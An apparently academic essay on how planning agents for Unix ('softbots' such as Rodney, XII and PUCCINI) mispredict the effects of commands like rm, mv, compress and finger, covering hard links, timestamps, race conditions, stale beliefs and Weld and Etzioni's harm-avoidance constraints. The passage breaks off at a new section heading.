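
A missing slash may not explain every case. bit-tech's *Steam for Linux hit by file-deletion bug* (2015) reported that the deletion also ran when Steam's data directory was missing, which fits keyvin's account of moving it. `cd` would also fail if the script's directory no longer existed. Hackaday adds that a second variable with no value triggered the function that cleared the folder. Whatever the cause, the shell followed its rules and `rm` deleted what its arguments named.

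Several ordinary protections did not help. The programmer had put the variable in double quotes, which prevent the shell from splitting a value but do not guard against an empty one. Even with the variable empty, the word stayed in the command because it still contained a slash. The current standard requires `rm` to refuse the root directory as an argument, a rule absent from The Open Group's *The Single UNIX Specification, Version 2* (1997). That rule would not have stopped the command, because the shell had already replaced `/*` with the names of the directories inside the root. The asterisk skipped dot files in the root directory, but `-r` deleted those further down, including the ones in users' home directories.

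File permissions prevented users without administrator rights from deleting the operating system, but these users still lost files on every connected drive where they had permission to delete them. TechRaptor reproduced the deletion on Fedora 21, another version of Linux, so the fault was not limited to keyvin's machine. Valve had released a fix by 20 January, according to Linux Today's *Linux Is Safe Again, Valve Fixes Steam Bug* (2015).

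One way to prevent the error is to write `${STEAMROOT:?}` in the `rm` line, which makes the shell stop the script if the variable is unset or empty. Without the colon, the shell stops only if the variable is unset, and `STEAMROOT` was set to the empty string. Lazarek and colleagues show another repair, which first checks that the path is not the root directory. If the programmer types `=` instead of `!=` in that check, the script deletes files only when the path is the root.

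The mistake was in the list of arguments passed to `rm`, so a better model of the command would not have predicted the loss. Lazarek and colleagues give a specification of `rm -f -r` that takes the arguments as given and is much like a planning operator: if the path exists before the command, it does not exist afterwards, and the command reports success. This leaves out permissions but is accurate for the files that users lost. A planner that applied it to the entries in `/home/ann/steam` would predict a clean folder for the new installation, while one that applied it to the entries in `/` would predict the loss of Ann's files.

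A softbot is less likely to make this error when it deletes a file already in its model, because the planner fills `?f` with a known object and checks its preconditions. The risk returns with run-time variables. Suppose a plan runs a command to find a directory, stores the answer in `!dir`, and then sends `rm -r !dir/*`. If the first command fails and the wrapper records its empty output as the answer, the softbot sends `rm -r /*`. The precondition `isa(!dir, directory)` can prevent this, but only if the softbot checks it again after `!dir` has a value and before sending the `rm` command.

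## Side effects, timestamps and errors that the operators omit

Even when the shell passes the right file names, a command may do more than its operator lists. Golden and colleagues required XII's operators to specify every effect of a command, although an operator could mark a value as unknown instead of predicting it. The table compares the operators described above with the usual behavior of the real commands.

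| Command | Effects in the operator | Origin of the operator | Real effects that it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| `wc` | counts of characters, words and lines | published | can update the file's access time |
| `ls` | directory, path and name of every file | published | can update the directory's access time |
| `finger` | names and logins of matching people | reconstructed | can run a program on the remote machine and add to its log |
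| `chmod` | file becomes group-readable | reconstructed | updates the file's status-change time |
| `mv` | new name or directory; a file with the target name no longer exists | reconstructed | can replace a file inside a target directory; updates directory timestamps |
| `rm` | file no longer exists | this effect published, the rest reconstructed | contents remain if the file has another name or is open |
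| `compress` | file is compressed, with a new name and unknown length | effect on length published, the rest reconstructed | creates a new file, which may have a different owner |

The omissions in the published `wc` and `ls` operators are small. The error in the `rm` operator is more serious, because its published effect is false whenever the file has a second name.

### Overwriting with `mv`

The reconstructed `mv` operator predicts that an existing file named `old` disappears when another file takes its name. It does not predict whether the command will ask first. According to The Open Group's *mv* (2024), the answer depends on the target's permissions and on where the command's input comes from:

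| Existing target | `mv`, input from a terminal | `mv`, input from elsewhere | `mv -i` |
|---|---|---|---|
| writable | replaces it | replaces it | asks first |
| read-only | asks first | replaces it | asks first |

Making a file read-only therefore does not protect it from being replaced by `mv`, which changes the directory's list of names and never writes to the old file. `mv` prompts a person at a terminal before replacing a read-only file, but it does not prompt a softbot that sends its commands through a pipe. Golden and colleagues write that XII's softbot exchanged strings with the shell, which does not establish whether `mv` would have treated the connection as a terminal.

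In 4.3BSD, a version of Unix from 1986, `mv -i` replaced existing files without asking whenever its input did not come from a terminal. Under the current standard, `mv -i` always asks before replacing a file, so a softbot has to be ready to answer. As with `rm -i`, a refusal leaves the files alone but can still count as success, so the softbot may record `paper.tex` as renamed to `old` and then print the wrong file when it runs `lpr old`.

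### Hard links and open files

Unix stores a file's contents separately from its names. Each directory entry, called a hard link, pairs a name with an inode number that identifies the file. Several entries can have the same number, and `rm` removes one of them. The Open Group's *unlink*, which specifies the system function that removes a name, requires the system to free the file's space only when no names remain and no program has the file open.

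Suppose a 1,000 MB disk holds 920 MB, and the user asks the softbot to bring disk use below 90 percent. A 40 MB file has two names, `run.dat` in the directory `data` and `spare.dat` in the directory `old`. Suppose also that someone has extended the `rm` operator so that deleting a file reduces disk use by the file's length. The planner then predicts that `rm run.dat` will leave 880 MB, or 88 percent, and treats the goal as achieved. The real result depends on facts that the operator does not mention:

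| Names before `rm` | Open in a program? | Disk use after `rm` |
|---|---|---|
| one | no | 880 MB (88%) |
| two | no | 920 MB (92%) |
| one | yes | 920 MB (92%) until the program closes the file |

The last case is common with log files, because the program that writes the log usually keeps it open. Files on a network disk are an exception. Linux man-pages (2026) warns that weaknesses in the protocol behind NFS, a system for sharing files between machines, can make a file disappear while a program is still using it.

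If a backup program has given every file a second name, a softbot could remove ten 40 MB files from the working directory, expecting to free 400 MB, without freeing any space. If it then checks `df`, which reports disk use, it will find that the figure is still 92 percent and look for something else to delete.

The Washington operators already distinguished a file from its name, but they put the name and the directory in separate facts. In this example the model would list two names and two directories for the same file, with nothing to connect `run.dat` to `data` and `spare.dat` to `old`. A more accurate reconstruction uses one fact for each directory entry:

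```
rm(?f, ?n, ?d)
  effects:  ¬entry(?d, ?n, ?f)
            when ?f has no other entry and no program has ?f open:
                ¬isa(?f, file)
                disk use falls by the length of ?f
```

The softbot can learn from `ls -l` how many names a file has. Finding out whether a program has the file open is harder, especially if the program belongs to another user.

Gardner, Ntzik and Wright, in *Local Reasoning about POSIX File Systems*, use a similar separation in a formal model, where names map to inode numbers, which map to contents. Their specification of `unlink` removes a single link and does not mention the contents. They assume that a separate step discards the contents once the last link is gone.

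Hard links also complicate `compress`, which writes a new file and then removes the old name. The Open Group's *compress, uncompress, zcat* (2024) gives 50 to 60 percent as the typical reduction for text. A 60 percent reduction would shrink the 40 MB file to 16 MB. If the file has only one name, disk use falls to 920 − 40 + 16 = 896 MB, which just meets the goal. If it has two, the original contents remain on disk under the other name, and disk use rises to 920 + 16 = 936 MB. The standard allows `compress` to refuse a file with several names. It does not specify whether `-f`, which forces compression, overrides the refusal, so versions may differ.

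The new file can also have a different owner. The standard requires `compress` to preserve the owner only if the user has the necessary privileges, and on most systems ordinary users cannot give files away. If Ann's softbot compresses Bob's file in a directory they share, the compressed file will normally belong to Ann. The reconstructed operator has no line about ownership, so under the STRIPS assumption the file still belongs to Bob in the planner's model.

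If `a` and `b` are two names for one file, The Open Group allows `mv a b` to do nothing, print an error or remove `a`. The reconstructed `mv` operator would instead delete the file from the model, because its overwriting effect applies to any file named `b`, including the one it is moving.

### Three timestamps

Unix records three times for each file:

- The **access time** is when a program last read the contents.
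- The **modification time** is when the contents last changed.
- The **status-change time** is when the file's stored details last changed, such as its permissions, owner or number of names. A change to the contents updates it too.

Directories have the same three timestamps. A directory's contents are its list of entries, so adding, removing or renaming a file updates the directory's modification time, while editing a file in place does not. The table shows the usual effect of each command on a file and its parent directory.

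| Command | File's access time | File's modification time | File's status-change time | Directory's modification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `wc`, `grep` | can change | same | same | same |
| `ls` | same | same | same | same |
| `chmod` | same | same | updated | same |
| `mv` within a disk | same | same | updated on some systems | updated |
| `mv` to another disk | copied from the original | copied from the original | new | updated |
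| `rm` on one of two names | same | same | updated | updated |
| `compress` | copied from the original | copied from the original | new | updated |

The rows for `rm` and `mv` within a disk follow *unlink(3p)*, a Linux manual page, and The Open Group's *rename, renameat* (2024). Manual pages sometimes disagree on such details. For example, the OpenSolaris page for `compress` lists "change times and modification times" among the properties the command keeps, while the standard lists access and modification times. If "change times" means status-change times, the page is almost certainly wrong, because creating the new file gives it a new status-change time.

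None of the printed Washington operators lists a causal effect on a timestamp, yet Rodney's midnight task, which compresses large files that nobody has modified for more than a week, depends on them. Suppose it is 30 March, and a directory contains four 12 MB files that were all last modified on 1 March, before the following events:

| Event on 29 March | Modification time now | Does Rodney compress it? |
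|---|---|---|
| Bob makes the file group-readable | 1 March | yes |
| Bob moves the file in from another disk | 1 March | yes |
| Ann searches the file with `grep` | 1 March | yes |
| a program adds one line to the file | 29 March | no |

All four decisions follow the request as worded. But a user who says "not modified for more than a week" may mean files that nobody is using, and Ann and Bob were using three of these files the day before. The softbot cannot tell from modification times alone whether anyone is using a file.

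Suppose the softbot archives any project directory whose modification time is more than a week old. Compressing an old file in the directory updates that time, so the softbot's own midnight task postpones the archiving. A program that adds results to an existing file every day does not update the directory's time, so the softbot may archive a project that is still running.

Rules based on last access time are more vulnerable, because even commands that only gather information can change which files they select. Suppose an administrator deletes any file in a shared scratch directory that nobody has read for 30 days. A user asks the softbot to find a file that contains the word "theorem", and the softbot runs `grep` on all 200 files in the directory. This updates every file's access time to today, so the clean-up won't delete any of them for another 30 days. An operator for `grep` with only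 observational effects would predict no change.

`compress` can cause the opposite error. It reads the whole file but gives the compressed version the original's access time. If nobody had read the file for 29 days, the clean-up can delete the compressed version two days later, even though the softbot was working on it that week.

System settings also affect the result. To save disk activity, Linux normally updates a file's access time only if the recorded one is more than a day old or is no later than the last change to the file. The search for "theorem" would still reset the access times of most files that were due for deletion. Some administrators turn off access-time updates, in which case the clean-up could delete files that people read every day. An author who writes one `wc` or `grep` operator for all these machines can only mark the new access time as unknown.

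### Observations with side effects

Other programs rely on access times. Zimmerman mentions a version of `finger` that reports when a person last read their mail and whether any unread mail is waiting. Unix programs often detect unread mail by checking whether the mailbox file's modification time is later than its access time, which would mean that mail has arrived since anyone last read the file. A softbot that searches Ann's mailbox with `grep` can update the access time, and `finger` may then report that Ann has read mail she has never seen.

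A `finger` request can also run a program that the person being looked up has attached to their entry on the server. The program could, for example, append the time of each request to a file. Administrators should be able to turn the feature off, and Zimmerman suggests it may be more trouble than it is worth. He also recommends that servers let administrators log incoming requests.

The softbot may have reason to make many such requests. One task that Etzioni and colleagues list is to send the user a message when a colleague named Neal logs in to a machine called `june`. The report does not name the command that Rodney used for these periodic checks, but a softbot that ran `finger` for Neal every ten minutes would make 144 requests a day. Each request could run Neal's program and add an entry to the log on `june`.

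A request can also involve a third machine. If a user types `finger neal@june@gateway`, `gateway` receives the request and opens its own connection to `june`. Zimmerman recommends that servers refuse to forward requests by default, because forwarding can give outsiders a path to machines inside a protected network.

If an operator lists only observational effects, the planner has no reason to avoid running the command again. LCW removes redundant `ls` and `finger` commands and, with them, their unlisted side effects, a benefit its designers did not discuss.

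### Commands that fail after changing something

After any failed command, even one that had already changed something, Rodney left its facts unchanged and backtracked to the most recent choice with an untried alternative. Etzioni and colleagues expected that it would eventually be able to "aggressively investigate" the cause of a failure.

This is reasonable if the failed command changed nothing. When `cd` fails because the softbot lacks permission, the softbot is still in the old directory and the model is still correct. The same is true of most failures to rename a file within one disk. The Open Group requires a failed rename to leave the file as it was, and to leave any existing target as it was unless there is a physical disk error.

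The system cannot move a file to another disk just by changing a directory entry. According to The Open Group, `mv` removes any existing target, copies the file and then removes the original, so if the copy fails, the old target is already gone.

Suppose `/backup` is on another disk with 5 MB free and contains last month's 20 MB `paper.tex`. The current version in `thesis` is 30 MB. The softbot runs `mv paper.tex /backup`. The command removes the old backup, which brings the free space to 25 MB, and then runs out of room while copying the new version. It prints an error and exits with a failure code.

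| | Before the command | Softbot's facts after the failure | Real state after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| current version in `thesis` | exists | exists | exists |
| last month's version in `/backup` | exists | exists | gone |
| incomplete copy in `/backup` | none | none | possible |

Backtracking removes the `mv` step from the plan but cannot restore the backup. Suppose the user has also asked the softbot to free space in `thesis` by deleting files that have a copy in `/backup`. According to the softbot's facts, `paper.tex` is one of those files. If the softbot deletes it, the user loses both complete versions, and the only sign of trouble was an error message about a full disk several steps earlier.

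A move between disks can also fail while `mv` is deleting the originals. If `mv` has copied a directory of 300 files but deletes only 120 of the originals, the softbot's facts will still place all 300 in the old directory. An alternative plan that moves that directory to a third disk will then move only the remaining 180.

`compress` is safer, because the standard requires it to leave the original unmodified if an error occurs. But it needs room for the new file before it can remove the old one, so it is most likely to fail when the disk is nearly full, which is also when a softbot is most likely to use it. With 10 MB free, for example, it cannot replace a 40 MB file with a 16 MB one. When it fails, some versions leave an incomplete `.Z` file beside the original. If the softbot frees some space and tries again, `compress` prompts before overwriting that file if its input comes from a terminal,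 and otherwise fails again. The Open Group warns programmers to check the exit status, not just whether a `.Z` file exists, before deleting the original.

`compress` can fail when nothing is wrong. If the compressed version would be larger than the original, the command leaves the file alone and exits with status 2. On AIX, IBM's version of Unix, it also writes a message, according to IBM's *Compressing files using the compress command*. This often happens with photographs and other data that are already compact. Rodney's midnight task would treat it as a failed step and look for another way to compress the file, although the sensible response is to move on to the next file.

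A permission problem can leave more files than the softbot's operators predict. Many shared directories have the sticky bit set, so anyone can create files there but users can normally remove only their own. Because the directory is writable, the preconditions of the reconstructed `rm`, `mv` and `compress` operators hold, but the commands can still fail on another user's file. In that case, `compress` normally deletes the new compressed file. With `-f` it keeps both files, and the standard does not specify whether it reports an error.

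Some problems do not affect the exit status. If `mv` copies a file to another disk but cannot preserve its owner or permissions, it prints a message but still reports success. Older versions did not print the message. The `mv` operator does not model permissions, so the softbot would keep treating the file as group-readable after Ann's co-authors had lost access to it.

Printing has a delayed version of the same problem. `lpr` succeeds once the file is in the printer's queue, but the reconstructed operator makes `printed(?f)` true immediately. Etzioni and colleagues handled this outside the operator, with a print action that runs `lpr`, monitors the printer until the job is complete, and messages the user if the paper runs out or another error occurs. As published, the action does not correct the softbot's facts or try another printer.

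Backtracking would have been safer if, after a failed command, the softbot had set every fact that the operator might have changed to unknown and discarded any LCW formula that depended on those facts. UWL already had "unknown" as a third truth value. In the backup example, the softbot would then have had to run `ls` in `/backup` before treating `paper.tex` as backed up. This precaution does not help with effects that the operator omits, since the softbot has no record of which other facts those effects might change.

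### The cost of fuller operators

The designers had practical reasons to keep operators short. Golden and colleagues thought it would be "cumbersome" to list even the LCW effects, which XII could derive from lines already in the operator. XII had no comparable way to derive timestamps. If forty commands each needed six lines, for the three timestamps of a file and the three of its directory, the library would grow by 240 lines, many of them conditional on the version of Unix.

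Planning for errors in advance would also require much more search. If a plan has ten commands, and each can succeed, fail harmlessly or stop partway, there are up to 3^10 = 59,049 combinations of results. Golden and colleagues considered this kind of planning appropriate for "critical domains with irreversible actions" but found the growth in planning time daunting. Since they classed `rm` as irreversible, their reasoning supports at least some advance planning for commands that delete files.

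Limiting search is a weaker reason to omit effects than to omit preconditions. An effect on access time gives the planner a little more to check but no new choices, unless a goal or another step involves access times. Leaving such effects out mostly saved time in writing the operators.

When the exact result is hard to predict, an author can mark the value as unknown with a single line, as the published `compress` operator does for length. This works for access times but is less useful for the effect of `rm` on disk use. A planner cannot rely on an unknown value to get disk use below 90 percent, so it would have no reason to choose `rm`. For that goal, the operator needs the condition about the file's other names and the programs that have it open, and the softbot has to run at least one extra command, such as `ls -l`, before it deletes anything.

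## Changes made by other users and programs

An operator lists only the effects of the softbot's own commands, but other people also change things on a shared machine. Etzioni and colleagues warned that an agent's beliefs about Unix "frequently become out of date", yet XII treated all its information as correct. Golden and colleagues described this as an assumption that the world changes more slowly than XII plans and executes.

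Timings that Golden published four years later give some idea of how long the world had to stay unchanged while the softbot worked. On one sample task, XII examined 3,619 plans and took about ten minutes. Its successor, PUCCINI, took 24 seconds on the same task and between 1 and 62 seconds on the full set of ten. If other people change a directory once an hour on average, at random times, the chance of at least one change during a task of t hours is 1 − e^(−t). That is 15 percent for the ten-minute run and 0.7 percent for the 24-second one. Veloso (1998) addressed changes that occur during planning itself and may require modifying an unfinished plan.

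The softbot also kept information after a task ended. In Golden and colleagues' experiments, it held an average of 155 LCW formulas, each a record that it had every fact of a certain kind. If outside changes made each formula false once a day on average, about six of the 155 would be false after an hour. This probably mattered little in the experiments, where each set of problems took less than two minutes of processor time with LCW, but it would matter more for a softbot that ran for days.

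### How a complete list goes out of date

Suppose Ann asks her softbot to make every file in a shared directory group-readable. The softbot lists the directory, records that its list of files is complete, and plans a `chmod` for each one. Ann's colleague Bob is working in the same directory.

| Time | Event | Files in the directory | Files in the model | LCW formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | softbot runs `ls -a` | `intro.tex`, `proofs.tex` | the same two | true |
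| 10:00:20 | Bob saves `results.tex`, which only he can read | three | two | **becomes false** |
| 10:00:30 | softbot runs `chmod g+r intro.tex` | three | two | false |
| 10:00:31 | softbot runs `chmod g+r proofs.tex` | three | two | false |
| 10:00:32 | softbot reports that every file is group-readable | three | two | false |

The formula became false at 10:00:20, but it stayed in the softbot's database. XII revises its LCW formulas when it receives information about a change, and here that information comes only from its own commands. If the softbot had moved `results.tex` into the directory itself, the planner would have found the conflict by comparing that step's effects with the goal. It makes no such comparison for Bob's save, which is not a step in the plan. Both `chmod` commands succeed, but neither is applied to the third file.

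Another `ls -a` would reveal the file, but XII skips sensing commands when LCW already covers the goal, so the false formula keeps it from looking again. Shaked and Weld propose the same rule in an example where the softbot needs a PDF file. It lists the root directory, finds only `paper.tex` and a subdirectory, and drops that `ls` from the possible actions. The softbot can then make a PDF from `paper.tex` with two more commands. If a colleague puts a finished PDF in the root directory in the meantime, the softbot will do this work unnecessarily.

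Some outside changes are easier to detect than others. The next table shows what happens when the softbot lists a directory and then prints each file by name with `lpr`.

| Change by another user | Error in the softbot's model | Result of printing |
|---|---|---|
| adds a file | the list is incomplete | succeeds but misses the new file |
| deletes a file | the list includes a missing file | error |
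| renames a file | the file has its old name | error |
| edits a file | the length may be wrong | prints the new version |
| replaces a file with another of the same name | facts about the old file now describe the new one | prints a different file |

Only the deletion and the renaming cause an error. *Integrating planning and execution for information gathering* describes Sage, a planner for large networks, where outside events can make actions fail and force the planner to replan. Replanning after a failure helps in those two cases but not in the other three, where every command succeeds.

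### Checking first and acting second

Even a fact that the softbot checked a moment ago can be false by the time it acts. Suppose the softbot has to rename `paper.tex` to `old` without overwriting an existing file. It runs `ls -a`, finds no file named `old`, and sends `mv paper.tex old`. If Bob creates `old` between the two commands, `mv` normally replaces his file and reports success. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race.

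Using `mv -i` reduces the risk of overwriting Bob's file but does not eliminate it. The command checks whether `old` exists before renaming the file. If Bob's file appears between the check and the rename, `mv` replaces it without prompting.

A different pair of commands avoids this loss. `ln paper.tex old` gives the file a second name, and `rm paper.tex` then removes the first. The system function behind `ln` fails if the new name already exists, and it checks for the name and creates it in a single step. But many editors save a document by writing a new file and moving it to the original name. If Bob saves `paper.tex` this way between the `ln` and the `rm`, the `rm` deletes his new version.

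These races are hard to see in an operator because its preconditions describe a file, `?f`, while the shell receives only a name, `?n`. Another user can change which file the name refers to. For example, the softbot may have checked that Ann owns `notes.tex` in the shared directory. Bob then replaces the file with a symbolic link of the same name to Ann's private diary. The command `chmod g+r notes.tex` follows the link and makes the diary group-readable.

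### Why a single command is not atomic

POSIX makes some system operations atomic. When a program renames a file over an existing one on the same disk, anyone who opens that name gets either the old file or the new one. A program can also ask the system to create a file only if the name is free, and if two programs try this at once, only one succeeds. Most shell commands perform many system operations, and POSIX does not make the whole sequence atomic.

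The guarantee is weaker for reading a directory. POSIX does not specify whether the results include a file that someone adds or removes during the read. If Bob renames `draft.tex` to `final.tex` while `ls` is running, the output may include both names or neither. An LCW formula based on that output can be false from the start.

`compress` has a longer gap, since it reads the whole file before it removes the original. If a program adds a line to `run.log` after `compress` has read to the end but before it removes the file, the line is missing from `run.log.Z` and is lost with the original. If the program keeps the log open, it continues writing to a file that no longer has a name, and the system discards those lines when the program closes the file. Rodney's midnight task reduces this risk by choosing files that nobody has modified for a week, but a program can keep a log open for longer than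 that without writing to it.

Standard Unix file locks offer limited protection because they are advisory, which means that they affect only programs that check for them, and commands such as `chmod` and `rm` normally do not. Formal proofs can also fail to rule out interference from other users and programs. For example, the model of POSIX file systems by Gardner, Ntzik and Wright covers only programs that run one at a time.

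### Polling and maintain goals

Etzioni and colleagues define an event as a change in a statement's truth value. Rodney checks for events periodically, so it can miss a change that is reversed before the next check. If it checks every ten minutes whether Neal is logged in, it has a 40 percent chance of detecting a four-minute login. It will detect an hour-long login, but five minutes late on average.

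A second gap occurs between noticing an event and responding to it. One of the published requests tells Rodney to print a long paper when a printer becomes idle. However often Rodney checks the printer, another user can send a 200-page job after the last check but before Rodney runs `lpr`.

Each check must also be a fresh observation. Rodney's planner could satisfy a goal from stored facts, and Etzioni and colleagues do not explain how the goal manager kept the planner from reusing the previous answer. The same method would need particular care with XII, because once the softbot had an LCW formula covering everyone logged in to `june`, the planner would skip later checks until something removed the formula.

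A planner given a maintain goal acts repeatedly to keep a condition true. In one published example, the condition is that every Lisp program in a directory is compiled for two types of processor. If Bob edits a program at 2:00 and Rodney recompiles it at 2:10, anyone who runs the compiled version in between gets the old program. Rodney also has to detect the edit, perhaps by comparing timestamps, because simply checking that a compiled version exists would find the old one.

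The softbot cannot repair every violation. Even if Rodney, Ann's softbot, repeats its listing and finds `results.tex`, it cannot make the file group-readable, because Bob owns the file. It can only tell Ann or ask Bob to change the permissions.

### Giving beliefs an expiry time

In a footnote, Golden and colleagues write that the actual softbot relaxed XII's assumption that its information was correct. It attached expiration times to its facts and LCW formulas, and it could recover from errors caused by wrong information. The paper omits the details, including how the softbot chose the times.

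Any choice is a trade-off between accuracy and repeated sensing. The table is again based on an average of one outside change an hour and a softbot that constantly needs the list and runs `ls` whenever the old one expires.

| Lifetime of the list | Chance that it is out of date when it expires | `ls` commands per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.3% | 360 |
| 1 minute | 1.7% | 60 |
| 10 minutes | 15% | 6 |
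| 1 hour | 63% | 1 |

When another user or program changes something, the planner's information about it can be out of date until that information expires. A shorter lifetime reduces this period but brings back many of the redundant commands that local closed-world (LCW) information was meant to eliminate.

A single lifetime would not suit every kind of stored fact, because the list of users on a busy machine can change every minute, while the programs in `/bin` may stay the same for months. The softbot that Etzioni and Weld describe could probably keep its record of everyone named Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon for weeks, although a new Mitchell could arrive the next day.

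An LCW formula must also expire no later than the facts it covers. Suppose the fact that `paper.tex` is in `/tex` expires first. The softbot deletes that fact but keeps the formula for `/tex`, so it concludes from the missing fact that the file is not there.

### Observing just before or just after the action

Observing immediately before acting leaves other users and programs much less time to make changes in between. XII uses LCW to skip sensing commands, which means relying on older observations, but the planner could make an exception and require a new observation before a command with an irreversible effect, such as `rm`. In most cases this would reduce the gap from minutes to a fraction of a second, but a change could still occur between the two commands.

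In Ann's case, `chmod g+r *` would work better than the stored list, because the shell would include `results.tex` when it expanded the asterisk. The command would fail on that file because Bob owns it, and the error would show the softbot that the goal was not met. As with `rm *`, the command would miss only files added after the expansion.

Golden also gave PUCCINI verification links, which let the planner assume that a condition held, run a command that depended on it, and then observe whether the assumption was true. He still described the softbot's information as "incomplete (but correct)". PUCCINI solved all ten sample tasks with these links and only two without them, but Golden cautions that the comparison is not entirely fair because the operators for `ls` and `finger` relied on the links.

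A verification link protects the condition from the softbot's own steps between the action and the observation, but not from changes made by other users. Suppose the softbot runs `chmod g+r /papers/*` to make `aips.tex` group-readable, then runs `ls` to verify that the file was in `/papers` when `chmod` ran. If Bob moves the file there between the two commands, the softbot will wrongly conclude that `chmod` changed its permissions. The softbot could avoid this mistake by checking the file's permissions directly.

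Printing had been a problem for the softbot team from the beginning. As Golden explains, `lpr` sends a file to the printer but gives the softbot no information about the resulting job. So PUCCINI runs `lpq`, which lists the printer's queue, to check that the job exists. But if a short document finishes printing before `lpq` runs, its job is no longer in the queue. A softbot that treats the missing job as a failure could print the document twice.

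## How an omitted effect defeats a test for harm

*The First Law of Robotics*, by Weld and Etzioni, opens with a softbot that brings disk use below 90 percent by deleting irreplaceable files without first copying them to tape. To prevent such harm, they have the planner test each command before adding it to a plan. The test compares the effects listed in the command's operator with the conditions the user wants to protect, so it cannot detect harm from an effect that the operator omits.

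Weld and Etzioni considered more powerful methods. A user could assign a value to every possible state of the world, but the planner would then have to find the best plan instead of any acceptable one, and in the worst case it would examine every possible plan. An agent could try to prove in a general temporal logic that each action was harmless, but that would take too much computation. Engineers could build safe reactions into an agent that does not plan, but they would have to repeat the work for every goal and every user's idea of harm. Weld and Etzioni chose a less expressive language because testing for harm in it needed little computation and it fitted easily into existing planners.

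### Two kinds of constraint

A `dont-disturb` constraint names a condition that no action of the agent may make false. This example protects files that have no copy on tape, where ∨ means "or":

```
dont-disturb( written.to.tape(?f) ∨ isa(?f, file) )
```

For every file, at least one of the two statements must stay true: either the file is on tape or it still exists. More precisely, a plan satisfies `dont-disturb`(C) if the following holds after every step j and for every choice θ of objects to replace the variables in C:

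if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

W₀ describes the world before the plan starts, Wⱼ describes it after step j, and ⊨ means that the statement on the right follows from the description on the left.

The comparison with W₀ means that the agent must not create new violations but need not repair old ones. If a constraint forbids making any of Gore's files readable and his `.plan` file is already readable, the agent can leave that file alone. The comparison also ensures that constraints never contradict one another, since an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. If constraints instead required the agent to make conditions true, no algorithm could determine in every case whether a set of them was consistent.

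A `restore` constraint is weaker. The agent may make the condition false during the plan but should make it true again by the end, unless the goal G requires otherwise:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

Here Wₙ describes the world after the last step. For example, `restore(compressed(?f))` requires the softbot to recompress any file it uncompressed while carrying out the plan.

Weld and Etzioni rank `dont-disturb` above the user's goal and the goal above `restore`. A softbot should therefore refuse to free disk space if it can do so only by deleting protected files, but it should finish a task even if it must leave a file uncompressed to do so.

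### The violation test

The function `violation(E, C)` returns the conditions under which an effect E would break a constraint C. If the effect is ¬P and the constraint protects P ∨ Q, the function returns ¬Q, because making P false breaks the constraint only if Q is also false. A result of "true" means that the effect always breaks the constraint, and "false" means that it never does.

Each call takes time proportional to *e* × *c*, or O(*ec*), where *e* is the number of individual changes in the operator's effects and *c* is the number of simple statements in the constraint after conversion to a standard form. Checking an `rm` operator with three effects against the two-statement tape constraint takes about six comparisons, and checking it against twenty such constraints would take about 120.

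If every result is "false", the planner adds the command without further checks. Otherwise, it has four possible responses:

| Response | When it is available | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|
| disavow | the effect was already true before the plan began | adds the command |
| confront | the effect is conditional | adds the goal of making its condition false when the command runs |
| evade | the constraint has another way to stay true | adds the goal that the circumstances returned by `violation` not hold after the command |
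| refuse | always | leaves the command out and looks for another way to reach the goal |

Disavowal covers cases such as temporary files. If the softbot creates a file and later deletes it, the deletion only restores the original situation.

The choice of response also affects the search. Refusal can speed up planning because it leaves fewer options, but the planner may have to search much deeper for a safe plan or may never stop. Confrontation and evasion leave the number of options unchanged but can add goals.

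Weld and Etzioni apply the test to `rm paper.tex`, whose operator has the effect `¬isa(paper.tex, file)`. The result is:

```
violation( ¬isa(paper.tex, file),
           written.to.tape(?f) ∨ isa(?f, file) )
    =  ¬written.to.tape(paper.tex)
```

Deleting `paper.tex` therefore breaks the constraint unless the file is on tape. The planner cannot disavow the effect, because the file exists at the start, and cannot confront it, because the effect has no condition. It must either evade the conflict or not use `rm`. To evade the conflict, it needs the file to be on tape after the `rm`. Since `rm` does not change what is on the tape, the planner can archive the file beforehand.

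This is the right answer, and it depends on a single line in the `rm` operator.

### Renaming one file over another

Now suppose the user asks the softbot to give `draft.tex` the name `paper.tex`. The directory already contains a different file named `paper.tex`, which is not on tape. Call the draft `f1` and the existing paper `f2`. The following operator is a deliberately incomplete reconstruction that lists only the change of name:

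```
mv-short(?f, ?n, ?t)
  effects:  name(?f, ?t)
            ¬name(?f, ?n)
```

The same tape constraint applies. The planner runs the test on both effects:

```
violation( name(f1, paper.tex),   written.to.tape(?f) ∨ isa(?f, file) )  =  false
violation( ¬name(f1, draft.tex),  written.to.tape(?f) ∨ isa(?f, file) )  =  false
```

Neither effect concerns tapes or the existence of files, so the planner adds the command. The real `mv` normally replaces the old `paper.tex`, so the user loses it. In the softbot's model, `f2` still exists, and the directory now has two files named `paper.tex`. A general law that file names in a directory are unique would expose the contradiction, but Weld and Etzioni exclude such laws.

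The missing effect is the one in the fuller `mv` operator given earlier:

```
for every ?x, when isa(?x, file), in(?x, ?d) and name(?x, ?t):
    ¬isa(?x, file)
```

With this line added, the test returns `¬written.to.tape(?x)` for any file `?x` that meets the condition. Here that file is `f2`, which exists at the start, so the planner cannot disavow the effect, but it has three other options:

- **Confront.** The planner adds the goal that no file in the directory be named `paper.tex` when `mv` runs. It could rename the old file to `paper.old` first, which requires another `mv` and another test in case `paper.old` exists. Deleting the old file would also free the name, but the test would flag that `rm`.
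- **Evade.** The planner archives the old `paper.tex` before the new file replaces it.
- **Refuse.** The planner looks for another way to meet the request. If there is none, the softbot tells the user that it cannot safely carry it out.

The added effect also changes what the softbot must know. Weld and Etzioni assume complete information, but a real softbot may not know whether `paper.tex` exists. That made no difference to the plan with the short operator, but with the full operator the softbot must establish either that no file has that name or that any such file is on tape. Establishing that no such file exists requires a complete list of the directory, so the softbot may need to run `ls -a` before it can rename a file.

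| Existing `paper.tex` | Test with the short operator | Test with the overwriting effect | Result of running `mv` alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no conflict | the condition is already false, so `mv` is safe | no loss |
| on tape | no conflict | the tape copy satisfies the constraint | the old version survives on tape |
| not on tape | no conflict | confront, evade or refuse | the user loses the old version |
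| unknown | no conflict | find out first, or make it safe in either case | depends on the directory |

Even the fuller operator omits the case where `mv` replaces a file inside a target directory, so the test would again find no conflict there.

### A backup followed by an edit

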